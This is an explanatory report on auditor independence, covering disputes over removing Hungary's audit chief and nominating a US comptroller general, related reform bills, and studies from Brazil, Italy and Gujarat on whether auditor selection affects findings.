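Hungary has several of these safeguards. The president of its State Audit Office must win the votes of two-thirds of all MPs in a secret ballot and serves for twelve years. Parliament has 199 seats, so a candidate needs 133 votes. In July 2022 László Windisch got 136, with 23 against and 11 invalid ballots, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian parliament elects state audit office head*. A parliamentary committee had nominated him on the recommendation of the governing alliance, led by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party.

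Like the 67-seat party in the imaginary chamber, that alliance could act alone, so neither the supermajority nor the separate nomination required it to persuade anyone else. Dialogue, an opposition party, objected that Fidesz routinely used its two-thirds majority to install its own people without real discussion. Dialogue also accused the audit office of punishing opposition parties with unjustified fines, as quoted in Hungarian Politics' *New president elected to State Audit Office for 12 year term* (2022).

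Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats itself. In his victory speech, Magyar called on Windisch, the audit office's president, and several other senior officials to resign. The office replied that Windisch had been elected by a two-thirds majority for a twelve-year term, according to 444's *Az Alkotmánybíróság és az Állami Számvevőszék reagált* (2026).

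Magyar accuses the audit office of both bias and neglect. Origo's *Az Állami Számvevőszék elnökének lemondását követeli Magyar Péter* (2026) reports his claim that under Windisch the office regularly fined the parties then in opposition and found nothing wrong at Fidesz. He also says the office began to investigate people linked to a former central bank governor only after several hundred billion forints had disappeared. On the central bank, the office replies that it was the first to file a criminal complaint.

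In October Windisch asked Hungary's president, András Baka, to step in, arguing that the prime minister's attacks had gone beyond political debate and endangered the country's checks and balances (Kolozsi, *Windisch a köztársasági elnökhöz fordult*, 2026). Fidesz had removed Baka as chief justice in 2011, which the European Court of Human Rights later ruled unlawful (Kyiv Independent, *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally*, 2026). He became president in August 2026 because Tisza had amended the constitution to end his predecessor's term early.

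Removing Windisch under the existing law would be difficult even for a party with two-thirds of the seats. Origo's *Furcsa helyzet állt elő Windisch László ügyében, újabb Alaptörvény-módosítás is jöhet* (2026) covers a post on the obstacles by Botond Fülöp, a lawyer sympathetic to Tisza. Parliament may dismiss the head of the audit office by a two-thirds vote for culpably failing to perform their duties. However, the parliamentary immunity committee must start the process, and Tisza has no majority there because government and opposition have equal numbers.

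Fülöp identified one way around the committee's discretion. The committee would have to act if the Integrity Authority, an anti-corruption body, reported that Windisch had failed to declare his assets or had deliberately misstated something important. Windisch had tried and failed to remove the head of that authority. Fülöp concluded that, without such a report or a resignation, the government would very probably have to change the law or the constitution to remove Windisch.

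It has the votes to do both. The government argued that it had to overhaul key institutions so that officials chosen by the previous majority could not paralyse the state, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. In November Magyar told parliament that the government was not attacking the head of the audit office but was going to replace him. He did not explain how, according to Világgazdaság's *Mielőtt elindult Berlinbe, Magyar Péter nyilvánosan megfenyegette a legfontosabb állami intézmény vezetőjét* (2026). Windisch's term runs until 2034.

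In early December Tisza MPs introduced a bill to end the term of the head of the competition authority on 1 January 2027, more than five years early. The bill would also put three people in charge of the authority and ban reappointment to the same post, changes that a supporter of independent institutions might welcome. *Ennyi volt* (2026), a report in the business daily Világgazdaság, notes that the EU's top court had already ruled against Hungary for cutting short the term of its data protection commissioner in 2012. That ruling may not help Windisch much, because it rested on an EU directive requiring data protection authorities to be independent.

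As of 3 December Windisch was still in office and was arguing with Prime Minister Magyar about a documentary on Tisza's election campaign. The audit office had asked the film's makers for their budget and correspondence with the party. It said it had sent similar requests to groups on the other side, including Megafon, which Magyar accuses of being a channel for hidden Fidesz funding. These details come from Portfolio's *Ez is elmúlik* (2026), whose title, "This too shall pass", was Windisch's reply to Magyar.

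The safeguards have kept Windisch in his post for almost eight months, although Prime Minister Magyar wants him out. Whether that is good depends on whether Magyar's accusations are true, which the safeguards cannot show. They also would not protect any auditor, fearless or partisan, for long against a majority large enough to rewrite them.

### Sierra Leone and Cyprus: judge-like protection

Two heads of audit offices lost their jobs in 2024 despite having protections modelled on those of judges. In Sierra Leone, President Julius Maada Bio suspended the auditor-general, Lara Taylor-Pearce, in November 2021, shortly before her office was due to deliver its report on the 2020 accounts, as critics pointed out. A tribunal examined the case, and parliament voted in December 2024 to remove her for professional misconduct. The tribunal and the vote were meant to make dismissal difficult, but she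 had been out of office for three years by the time MPs voted. A strict removal procedure protects an auditor much less if the president can suspend them as soon as it begins.

In Cyprus, the Supreme Constitutional Court dismissed the auditor-general, Odysseas Michaelides, for inappropriate conduct in September 2024. The attorney-general, who had clashed with him repeatedly in public, had requested the dismissal. Supporters of Michaelides saw the case as punishment for pursuing corruption. Whatever the merits of the case, "inappropriate conduct" can be interpreted broadly, and an official at odds with the auditor was able to start the proceedings. Even when a court decides on removal, therefore, the grounds need to be tightly defined, as OECD/IDI recommend.

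### Help from other auditors

Heads of audit offices who are under threat can also seek help from abroad. Through its SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism, IDI assesses threats to an audit office's independence and tries to reduce them. Between 2018 and 2025 it opened 18 cases, which led to four reports and seven statements of concern. Nine came from the European regional group of audit offices, five from Africa, and four from Latin America and the Caribbean.

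These figures are very weak evidence of where auditors are safest. Europe's share may be high partly because European auditors are more willing to complain, and an auditor who is very frightened of the government may never contact IDI. The scheme can make a dismissal more embarrassing, which matters more to some governments than to others, but it cannot reinstate anyone.

### What distance costs

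Those who prefer the auditor to be an officer of the legislature can reply that an auditor without allies in parliament may write excellent reports that nobody reads. In a questionnaire covering 100 parliamentary chambers, cited by OECD/IDI, 90% said that they received audit reports, but only 66% had clear procedures for reviewing them, so at least 24 chambers receive reports without such procedures. This evidence gives some support to both sides, since it suggests that a formal link to parliament does not guarantee readers, but weakening the link would hardly attract more.

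An isolated office would also struggle to defend its budget. In the 2023 survey, 44% of audit offices reported interference in their budget process, including cuts and late payments. A court can cancel an unlawful dismissal, but it is poorly suited to decide how many accountants the office needs next year. Legislators can decide that, and they are more likely to defend the office's funding if they regard the auditor as partly theirs.

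Germany's experience suggests that an audit office can be largely independent of the legislature and still be useful to it. The constitution gives members of the federal audit office the independence of judges, and the Bundestag makes good use of their work. Each member of its budget committee follows a particular area of spending for a whole legislative term, which is long enough to become expert in it. OECD/IDI think that this makes them less likely to read technical findings in a purely partisan way. Keeping legislators out of appointment and removal does not require keeping them at a distance from the auditor's reporting, and the strongest arguments for distance apply only to appointment and removal.

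More distance also makes a bad auditor harder to remove. If Magyar is right about the fines, parliament can wait until 2034 or hope that the evenly divided committee agrees to begin proceedings. Changing the law would be much quicker, but parliament could remove the auditor that way just as easily if Magyar were wrong.

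## The dispute over who should choose the head of the US Government Accountability Office

Leaders of both parties in Congress are supposed to recommend candidates for comptroller general, the head of the GAO. The President, whose departments the GAO audits, then nominates someone, and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee. In November 2026, with his party about to lose control of Congress, President Trump nominated a senior official from his own budget office. Senators are still arguing about the nomination.

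### Who nominates, confirms and removes

Section 703 of the federal code on money and finance (govinfo, *Title 31*) sets the rules. When the post of GAO head falls vacant, ten members of Congress form a commission. They are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of the committee in each chamber that oversees the GAO. The commission must recommend at least three people, and the President may ask for more names. The appointee serves a single fifteen-year term.

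Commission seats go with these offices, so elections decide the party balance. A party has six of the ten seats if it controls both chambers and five if it controls one. Section 703 has no rule on whether the commission must meet, how many votes a name needs, or whether the President must pick from the list. It also sets no qualifications for the comptroller general, although the same chapter of the code requires that the GAO's inspector general, who has a much smaller job, be chosen for ability and integrity "without regard to political affiliation".

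Only Congress can start the process of removing the comptroller general, either by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution requires notice, an opportunity for a hearing, and one of five grounds: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The President can veto the resolution, which would usually stop the removal because Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override.

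### From Wilson's veto to the 1980 commission

The first dispute over the office was about who could remove its head. In June 1920 President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the bill that would have created the office because the bill let Congress remove the comptroller general by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without the President's signature. Wilson supported the rest of the bill, but he argued that the constitutional power to appoint an officer includes the power to remove that officer, and that Congress could not take away either power.

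Congress switched to a joint resolution the following year, and President Warren Harding signed the Budget and Accounting Act on 10 June 1921. Under the act, presidents could veto the removal of the office's head but could not dismiss the head themselves. The act listed the grounds for removal and added "for no other cause and in no other manner", words that later revisers cut as unnecessary. The New Republic's *Russell Vought's Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years* points out that the same act created the President's budget bureau, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

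For almost sixty years the President then chose the nominee without formal advice from Congress. *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process*, from the Washington think tank R Street, presents the 1980 law that created the commission as a partial correction, made when Congress was doing more oversight after the Watergate scandal. Legislators could now suggest candidates, but the President still chose the nominee. In the original wording, the commission submitted names to the President "for consideration", which suggests that the list was advice. The revisers dropped that phrase as surplus too.

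Custom filled the gaps in the text. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, says the commission process had taken place three times before 2026, and that each time the President chose someone with support in both parties (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The 2010 search took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants. The Senate then confirmed Gene Dodaro by unanimous consent, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*. But the process could be so slow that an acting head ran the GAO for 25 months in the 1990s.

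### Findings against the President's budget office

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 makes the comptroller general more important to a President than most auditors are to a government. It limits the President's power to withhold ("impound") money that Congress has approved. The GAO gives opinions on whether the executive has broken the act, and the comptroller general can sue to have the money released.

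In January 2020, the GAO found that OMB had broken the law by delaying aid to Ukraine. OMB had called this a "programmatic delay" meant to ensure that the spending fitted President Trump's foreign policy. Roll Call's *Trump OMB nominee OK'd by Budget panel, ready for floor vote* (2020) reports that after the finding, OMB officials argued that opinions from a legislative office do not bind the executive. Russell Vought, now OMB's director, was its acting director at the time of the delay.

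The findings have increased in Trump's second term. In 2025 the GAO found that the federal disaster agency had unlawfully withheld money from several relief and mitigation programmes. In September 2026 it ruled against a $810 million "pocket rescission", in which the administration holds money back until the legal authority to spend it expires. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) cites a count of 12 violations by OMB.

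Vought has attacked both the GAO's findings and the GAO itself. In September 2025 he told a conservative conference that the GAO was "something that shouldn't exist", and he later told agency heads to treat its opinions as non-binding, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). The White House also tried to place a team from its cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), inside the GAO. The GAO refused, saying that it belongs to the legislative branch. A conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, a senior Trump adviser, has sued the GAO, arguing that it is an executive agency.

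After the $810 million finding, Vought wrote that the GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal views depended on whether a Democrat was in the White House. Lawrence (2026), in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, points out that the GAO also raised legal problems with health insurance payments under President Obama and student loan forgiveness under President Biden. These two examples count against Vought's claim, though they do not prove that the office is even-handed. Twelve findings against one administration could reflect bias, or an administration that withholds a lot of money. Determining which would require comparing how the GAO treated similar conduct under different presidents.

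The GAO has so far issued opinions but has not sued. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?* cites Politico's reporting that members of both parties have urged it to sue. The pressure grew after a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that, as Lawrence reads it, indicated that nobody else may have standing to enforce the act, at least in certain cases. If that reading is right, a comptroller general who never sued would leave much of the law without anyone to enforce it, even if the GAO's reports were left unchanged.

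### The nomination of Eric Ueland

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a senior GAO official he had designated, became acting head. Republicans controlled both chambers and so held six of the commission's seats. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of Peters's committee and a commission member, said it would be a mistake to choose someone "real active in political processes" (quoted in Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). In January, Lawrence, a law professor, warned that the President might ignore any bipartisan list and try to force through a loyalist.

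The Republicans lost their majority in Congress in the November 2026 elections, with the change taking effect in January. Paul scheduled a hearing for 19 November that would cover an unnamed nominee for comptroller general. On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy director for management at OMB. Ueland had spent most of his earlier career as a Republican aide in the Senate, including as chief of staff to Majority Leader Bill Frist.

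At the hearing, which also covered a dozen other nominees, Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He told senators that his only conversation with Vought about the job had been to say he wanted it. He also said he had deliberately not read the GAO's reports on withheld funds, to avoid prejudging them. In later written answers, he described himself as "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify them.

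It was odd for Ueland to avoid the reports when he was preparing to run the office that wrote them. A judge might reasonably decline to comment on a pending case but is normally expected to know the law. Ueland's answers gave senators little evidence of how he would handle the most contentious part of the job.

The committee approved him 8 to 7 on 1 December, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

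### Did the commission recommend him?

Accounts of the commission's role differ. Peters says that it never met to discuss candidates, as does Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* quotes her as saying that her party had "chosen to look the other way on our own law". FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* reports that the GAO's website describes Congress sending the President a list before any nomination, and that this did not appear to have happened.

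However, RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), a strongly pro-Republican account, cites a Roll Call report that the six Republican members did send the White House three names. The other two besides Ueland were Brian DeBusk, a medical equipment executive, and Roland Foster, a longtime congressional aide. Democratic leaders complained that Paul had given them less than 24 hours to submit names of their own.

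Both accounts could be true, since six people can send three names without holding a meeting. It is less clear whether the list or the President's choice came first. Paul indicated to reporters that the White House had asked him to advance Ueland's name, and he would not say whether he had resisted. The list was a formality if the President picked Ueland first and his allies then built it around him.

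Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, argued in Fortune magazine that the law requires the commission to "jointly develop and transmit" a list. Section 703 does not contain the word "jointly" or make the list binding. Their better argument is that the law gives the task to "a commission", and six members acting without the other four look more like a party caucus. James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, told the hearing that the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law, but he was not "completely sure" about its spirit. That is probably a fair summary, although it is less certain than he suggested that the White House followed the letter.

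### The arguments over Ueland

Ueland's supporters can point out that the law gives the President the nomination and the Senate the final decision. They can also argue that he knows Congress well from decades of working there, and that an auditor benefits from having seen how a budget office works. Ueland called his OMB experience a "value add" and gave the GAO a "medium" grade, citing the 30 items still open on its list of high-risk government programmes. Paul complained that waste and fraud had got worse under Dodaro, but he blamed Congress for ignoring the GAO's recommendations, which is a weak reason to change the auditor.

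The strongest objection is that Ueland would come straight from an office the GAO has repeatedly found at fault. He could take charge of around two dozen current GAO investigations into matters involving the administration's spending. Section 703 does not require any gap between working for an audited body and running the GAO. John Roth, a former inspector general, compared Ueland to a football coach who decides to referee the game he was coaching. Ueland promised to consult the GAO's lawyers about recusing himself, but a recusal wide enough to remove most of the conflict would keep him out of the office's most important work.

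On 30 November, 540 former GAO employees warned the committee that if one party regards the office's leadership as partisan, it can easily dismiss even the strongest evidence. Career staff could keep producing careful work that had lost "the credibility that makes it useful to Congress". This could happen even if Ueland were scrupulously fair, because readers would have no way of knowing. More than 20 former inspectors general also opposed him, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

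The complaint about process carries more weight because several Republicans have made it, as well as former GAO staff and the Democrats who quote them. The former staff are not neutral about how their old office should choose its leader, and the Democrats have obvious reasons to want the post kept open until January. Among the Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine said that Ueland's link to Vought was troubling because only the GAO can sue over the kind of withholding that Vought had carried out.

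Senator John Curtis of Utah first called Ueland a partisan pick for a bipartisan office. Within a week he said he would vote yes because Ueland had given him clear commitments to uphold the GAO's independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026). Curtis promised to use his oversight powers to hold Ueland to those commitments. That seems difficult, because a senator cannot easily prove that a comptroller general had a bad motive for choosing not to sue.

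### One senator and the December calendar

Republicans have been confirming nominees in large groups with a single vote, including a December package of more than 100 names. Any senator can keep a nominee out of such a package, though the Senate can still vote on that person separately, according to Jewish Insider's *Sen. Thom Tillis blocks advancement of Sarah Rogers to lead USAGM* (2026), an article about another nominee.

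Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, refused to let Ueland's nomination through quickly, saying he could not imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from "the people that put him there". Republican leaders left Ueland out of the package. On 4 December Tillis refused again, calling the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). He described Ueland as a "wonderful human being" and complained that nobody had consulted the Democrats.

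Republican leaders can still hold a separate vote on Ueland, but it would use scarce floor time before the session ends. They will also lose a seat in mid-December, when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won the rest of an unexpired term, replaces a Republican. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends, the nomination lapses. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for a candidate acceptable to both parties.

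The commission itself has therefore provided very little protection. A retiring senator, who no longer needs his party's support to win an election, has held up the nomination by using a Senate custom about grouping votes. A similar nomination made in the first year of a Congress, with nobody retiring, might well have gone through.

From January the Democrats will hold six of the commission's ten seats. If they copied Paul's method, they could send Trump three names without consulting any Republicans, and he could ignore all three. They could also refuse to confirm anyone he nominated. The acting head would then stay on, perhaps for years. Lawrence warned that the administration might respond by denying the acting head's authority, and that senators might accept a poor nominee to avoid that fight.

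A long vacancy would not necessarily stop the GAO from publishing critical findings. It issued the $810 million finding under an acting head. It also reported in November that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit that turned out to be unsuitable as a detention centre. An acting official may find it harder to take the President to court, and Brown has not done so.

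If the Senate confirmed Ueland, his fifteen-year term would protect him from the next Congress. But Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) reports that, according to Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they held the presidency and both chambers. They would still need one of the listed grounds. "Inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" are broad enough that a determined majority could probably find one, and the next majority could use that precedent against an auditor it disliked.

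### Cutting the budget instead

Congress also sets the GAO's budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting it by about half. Congress did not adopt the cut, and the office now has more than $900 million a year and nearly 3,000 employees. Vought later wrote that Congress had tried to cut the GAO's spending because the office was partisan; officials rarely link an auditor's budget so openly to its findings.

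The GAO's defenders point to the money it saves. It recently reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits to the government in a fiscal year, roughly 70 times its budget. The GAO produces that figure itself, so it deserves some caution, but even a tenth of it would be about seven times the budget, and halving the budget would probably cost the government more than it saved.

A President who wants a less critical GAO would do much better to choose its head than to seek a cut in its budget. An appointment needs only a Senate majority and lasts fifteen years. A budget cut needs the agreement of both chambers, and a later Congress can restore the money, though it can't quickly replace experienced auditors who have left.

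### Two bills to move the choice to Congress

R Street argues that the present system lets "the overseen entity" appoint its overseer, and that Congress should make the whole choice itself. Congress already does this for the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after its buildings. Under a 2023 law, a commission of 12 legislators appoints the Architect by majority vote, without the President.

In December 2025, Ed Case, a Democratic representative from Hawaii, and two colleagues introduced a bill to do something similar for the GAO. Under *H.R. 6517* (2025), the existing ten-member commission would recommend one person, and both chambers would make the appointment by concurrent resolution. They could also remove the comptroller general by concurrent resolution, on the grounds already in the law. The bill would let three-fifths of both chambers dismiss the Librarian of Congress and the head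 of the Government Publishing Office, but that rule would not apply to the GAO.

The House has made more progress with H.R. 6028, which covers the Library of Congress, the Publishing Office and the Copyright Office. Trump had dismissed the Librarian in May 2025 and tried to dismiss the head of the Copyright Office. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 8 June 2026, after the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026). The Senate received it the next day, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026). A new bill with the same name, H.R. 10204, followed in September. The Senate received it on 15 September, the last step listed in FastDemocracy's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (2026).

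| | Present law for the GAO | H.R. 6517 for the GAO | H.R. 6028 for the Library and Publishing Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Commission of ten, at least three names | The same commission, one name | Four committee leaders jointly, three names |
| Who chooses | President nominates, Senate confirms | Both chambers | Four chamber leaders, by majority, from the three names |
| Who removes, apart from impeachment | Both chambers by joint resolution, which the President can veto | Both chambers, with no veto | Four chamber leaders, by majority |
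| Grounds for that removal | Five listed grounds | The same five | None needed |

The four leaders in H.R. 6028 are the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate's majority and minority leaders. Whoever wins the elections, two will normally come from each party, so a majority of three needs at least one vote from each. If this rule had applied to the GAO, Ueland would have needed support from Chuck Schumer or Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leaders. H.R. 6517 doesn't guarantee that the minority party has a say. It keeps a commission on which one party can hold six seats and then has both chambers vote, which is a weak check when the same party controls them. The minority would probably depend on the Senate's 60-vote threshold for ending debate, which no longer applies to nominations.

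H.R. 6028 is much weaker on removal. Three leaders could dismiss the official at any time for no reason, which may be tolerable for a librarian, but an auditor who exposed waste in a programme both parties liked would need more protection. H.R. 6517 keeps the listed grounds but revives the method of removal that Wilson vetoed in 1920, and a modern President would have the same motive to veto it. A better design for the GAO would let the four leaders choose its head and keep the present rules on removal, although a 2–2 split could leave the post empty for a long time.

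H.R. 6028 leaves out the GAO partly because other committees oversee it, according to *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office* in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. The article also predicts that OMB would oppose giving the GAO more protection. It calls the bill a missed opportunity and argues that Congress should have offered the White House control of the Copyright Office in exchange for control of the GAO.

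The GAO could also lose some of its power if Congress had full control of it. R Street reads *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision, as forbidding Congress to give executive power to its own officer. It sees no problem for an office that only audits, investigates and advises, but the comptroller general can also sue to make the executive branch release money it has withheld. The administration's lawyers would probably argue that suing to enforce a law is an executive act, and that argument would be stronger if Congress alone had appointed the comptroller general.

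## Does the way auditors are chosen change what they find?

Both sides in the argument over Ueland assume that the choice of comptroller general will affect what the GAO reports. This is plausible but hard to test, because a national audit office has only one head at a time and nobody can see what a rival candidate would have concluded from the same files. Researchers have learned more from places with many auditors, especially where a lottery decides who audits whom.

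### Brazil: a lottery among politicians and career officials

Each Brazilian state has an audit court, which examines the accounts of the state government and its municipalities. The court normally has seven councillors. The state legislature chooses four with few restrictions, and the governor chooses a fifth almost as freely. For the other two seats, the governor must pick a career auditor and a public prosecutor, each from a list of three that the court draws up. All seven can stay until a mandatory retirement age, and politicians cannot remove them. When a seat is temporarily empty, the substitute is usually a professional auditor who won the job in an open competition.

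Every year a lottery assigns each municipality's accounts to one member, who recommends whether the court should accept or reject them. The other members rarely disagree. In the four states with available figures, they disagreed in fewer than 9% of cases, and in three of those states in 3% or less.

In *Can Politicians Police Themselves?*, Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira (2016) used this lottery to compare the different kinds of member. Because chance decides who gets which accounts, a former politician and a career auditor on the same court should receive much the same mix of good and bad ones. If one rejects fewer, the reason is probably the person rather than the accounts. Some courts later reassigned cases, so the researchers based their estimates on the original draw.

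The data cover more than 22,000 sets of accounts from six states for 2000 to 2009, and 93 councillors and substitutes. On average the courts rejected about 25% of the accounts. In the table, "politically chosen" means chosen by the legislature or by the governor without a list.

| Who handles the accounts | Compared with | Change in the chance of rejection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Politically chosen councillor | Any career official | −2.3 |
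| Politically chosen councillor appointed by the mayor's party | Politically chosen councillor appointed by another party | −4.0 |
| Career official picked by the governor | Substitute | −3.4 |
| Politically chosen councillor | Substitute | −4.6 |
| Politically chosen councillor appointed by the mayor's party | Substitute | −9.3 |

The overall gap between politically chosen councillors and career officials is small, about two accounts in a hundred. The party gap is larger and more troubling, because a mayor's party has no bearing on whether the accounts are in order. Most of it comes from councillors appointed by two older parties known for patronage, while those appointed by two more programmatic parties showed no such bias. The researchers had not planned the last two comparisons in advance, so those figures deserve more caution than the others.

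The third comparison suggests that having one body draw up a shortlist for another to choose from may do little to limit favouritism. Brazil's governors have to choose career officials from a list of three, but the officials they chose rejected accounts at almost exactly the same rate as the politically chosen councillors. Career auditors vary a lot in strictness, and governors seem to pick the lenient ones. Auditors later appointed by a governor had rejected 37% of accounts before their appointment, compared with 45% for those never appointed by one. These are simple averages, so part of the gap may reflect which states the officials worked in. Hidalgo and colleagues also suspect that governors influence the lists, since sitting councillors often vote on who goes on them.

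The mix of parties on a court also mattered. Career officials were 8 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to reject accounts on more mixed courts, but no more likely where one party had appointed a large share of the political members. One explanation is that officials fear reprisals from a united bloc. If so, staggering the terms on an audit board could help its non-political members as well as stopping one party from filling it.

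The bias may come from former politicians' sympathy with mayors, especially those they know, rather than from deliberate favours. Councillors who were trading favours should have been most lenient towards large municipalities, whose mayors can deliver the most votes, and in audits due out before an election. The researchers found neither pattern. In large municipalities, the gap between politically chosen councillors and career officials disappeared, perhaps because more people were watching. If sympathy is the cause, a rule against corrupt bargains would do little to reduce the bias.

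The study's main weakness is that the lottery assigned accounts to people but did not determine how those people were chosen. Politicians and career officials differ in education, experience and friendships as well as in who appointed them, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The party comparison avoids some of this problem because it compares politically chosen councillors with one another. The comparisons with substitutes come from only three of the six states, and the study included just 13 career officials picked by governors, so a few unusual people could shift the results. The study also has no independent measure of which accounts deserved rejection, so the substitutes may have been too strict.

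### Italy: from the mayor's choice to a public draw

Italian municipalities hire self-employed accountants to check their budgets and advise on them. Until 2012 the municipal council appointed these auditors by majority vote, but the mayor always had a majority on the council, so in practice the mayor chose the auditors. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between December 2012 and 2015.

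*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015 to compare those that had already switched to choosing auditors by draw with those still waiting to switch. The draw removed many of the auditors' local ties. Before it, about 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% won a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, all three figures were around 1%.

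Municipal finances also improved. The budget surplus, excluding government transfers and interest payments, rose by about €16 per resident, or 8%, and debt repayments rose by a similar percentage. The improvement came from higher revenue rather than spending cuts. Municipalities collected over 20% more from the property tax on homes their owners did not live in, without a detectable rise in the tax rate. The increase was larger where more buildings had been missing from the tax records, so mayors had probably begun to pursue tax evaders they had previously left alone.

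The draw had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could hope for a second, which gives some support to single terms. Mayors served five years and auditors three, so even under the old system some mayors inherited an auditor chosen by a predecessor. Municipalities ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in years when the mayor had chosen the auditor. This supports the OECD's advice to keep auditors' terms out of step with elections, although the improvement from the draw was about twice as large as this difference for the surplus and over four times as large for debt repayments.

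Closeness may also have some value, because a local auditor might know where to look. In a later version of the paper, Vannutelli reports that the reform had the largest effects where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors, and that the effects grew with the auditors' expertise. A draw that replaced a friendly expert with an independent novice might therefore achieve less than its supporters hope. The Italian rules partly allow for this by requiring auditors in larger municipalities to have more experience.

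The study measured municipal budgets, not the contents of audit reports, which is its main weakness as evidence on what auditors find. The reform also changed several things at once, including who chose the auditor, the chance of reappointment, how far away the auditor lived, and which accountants entered the public-sector market. About 60% of the accountants who joined the new list had not been municipal auditors before.

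Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* and got the opposite result. Reported surpluses fell after the draw, and more municipalities showed signs of financial distress. The researchers think municipalities began reporting their accounts more honestly. To test this, they checked the accounts against Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented figures often don't fit the pattern. Municipal accounts in central and southern Italy fit it more closely after the reform, but the team found no such change across the country as a whole.

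Vannutelli replies that the results most likely differ because the studies covered different municipalities. Barone and colleagues included the five regions with special autonomy, which did not adopt the draw during the period and could set their own fiscal rules. That makes those regions a doubtful comparison group, so Vannutelli's estimate is probably more reliable. But Vannutelli and Barone's team also defined the surplus differently, and both treated their result as a success for independent auditors. If a rise in the surplus shows better discipline and a fall shows more honest reporting, the surplus alone cannot count against the reform. A better test would compare the auditors' reports with an independent measurement of the facts.

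### Gujarat: checking auditors against the chimney

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether the way auditors are chosen changes what they find. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. They then sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

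Under the old rules, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees, roughly $480 at the time, which was less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples. Many auditors had presumably skipped the measurements and made up readings that met the limit.

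The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms or giving firms more money to spend on their work.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary. The fall came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Capping a few extreme readings from plants under the old rules lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Plants had reason to worry about an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year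 before the experiment.

The researchers introduced three changes together and added a fourth in the second year, so these results don't show the effect of random assignment alone. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have had little effect on their own.

| Part of the reform | Why it might fail alone | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
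| Random assignment of auditors to plants | A low fee might still not pay for real measurements | None |
| A fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund | Plants could still look for a lenient auditor or pay one on the side | None |
| Unannounced re-checks of 20% of readings | Auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency | Tentative: under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a recent re-check |
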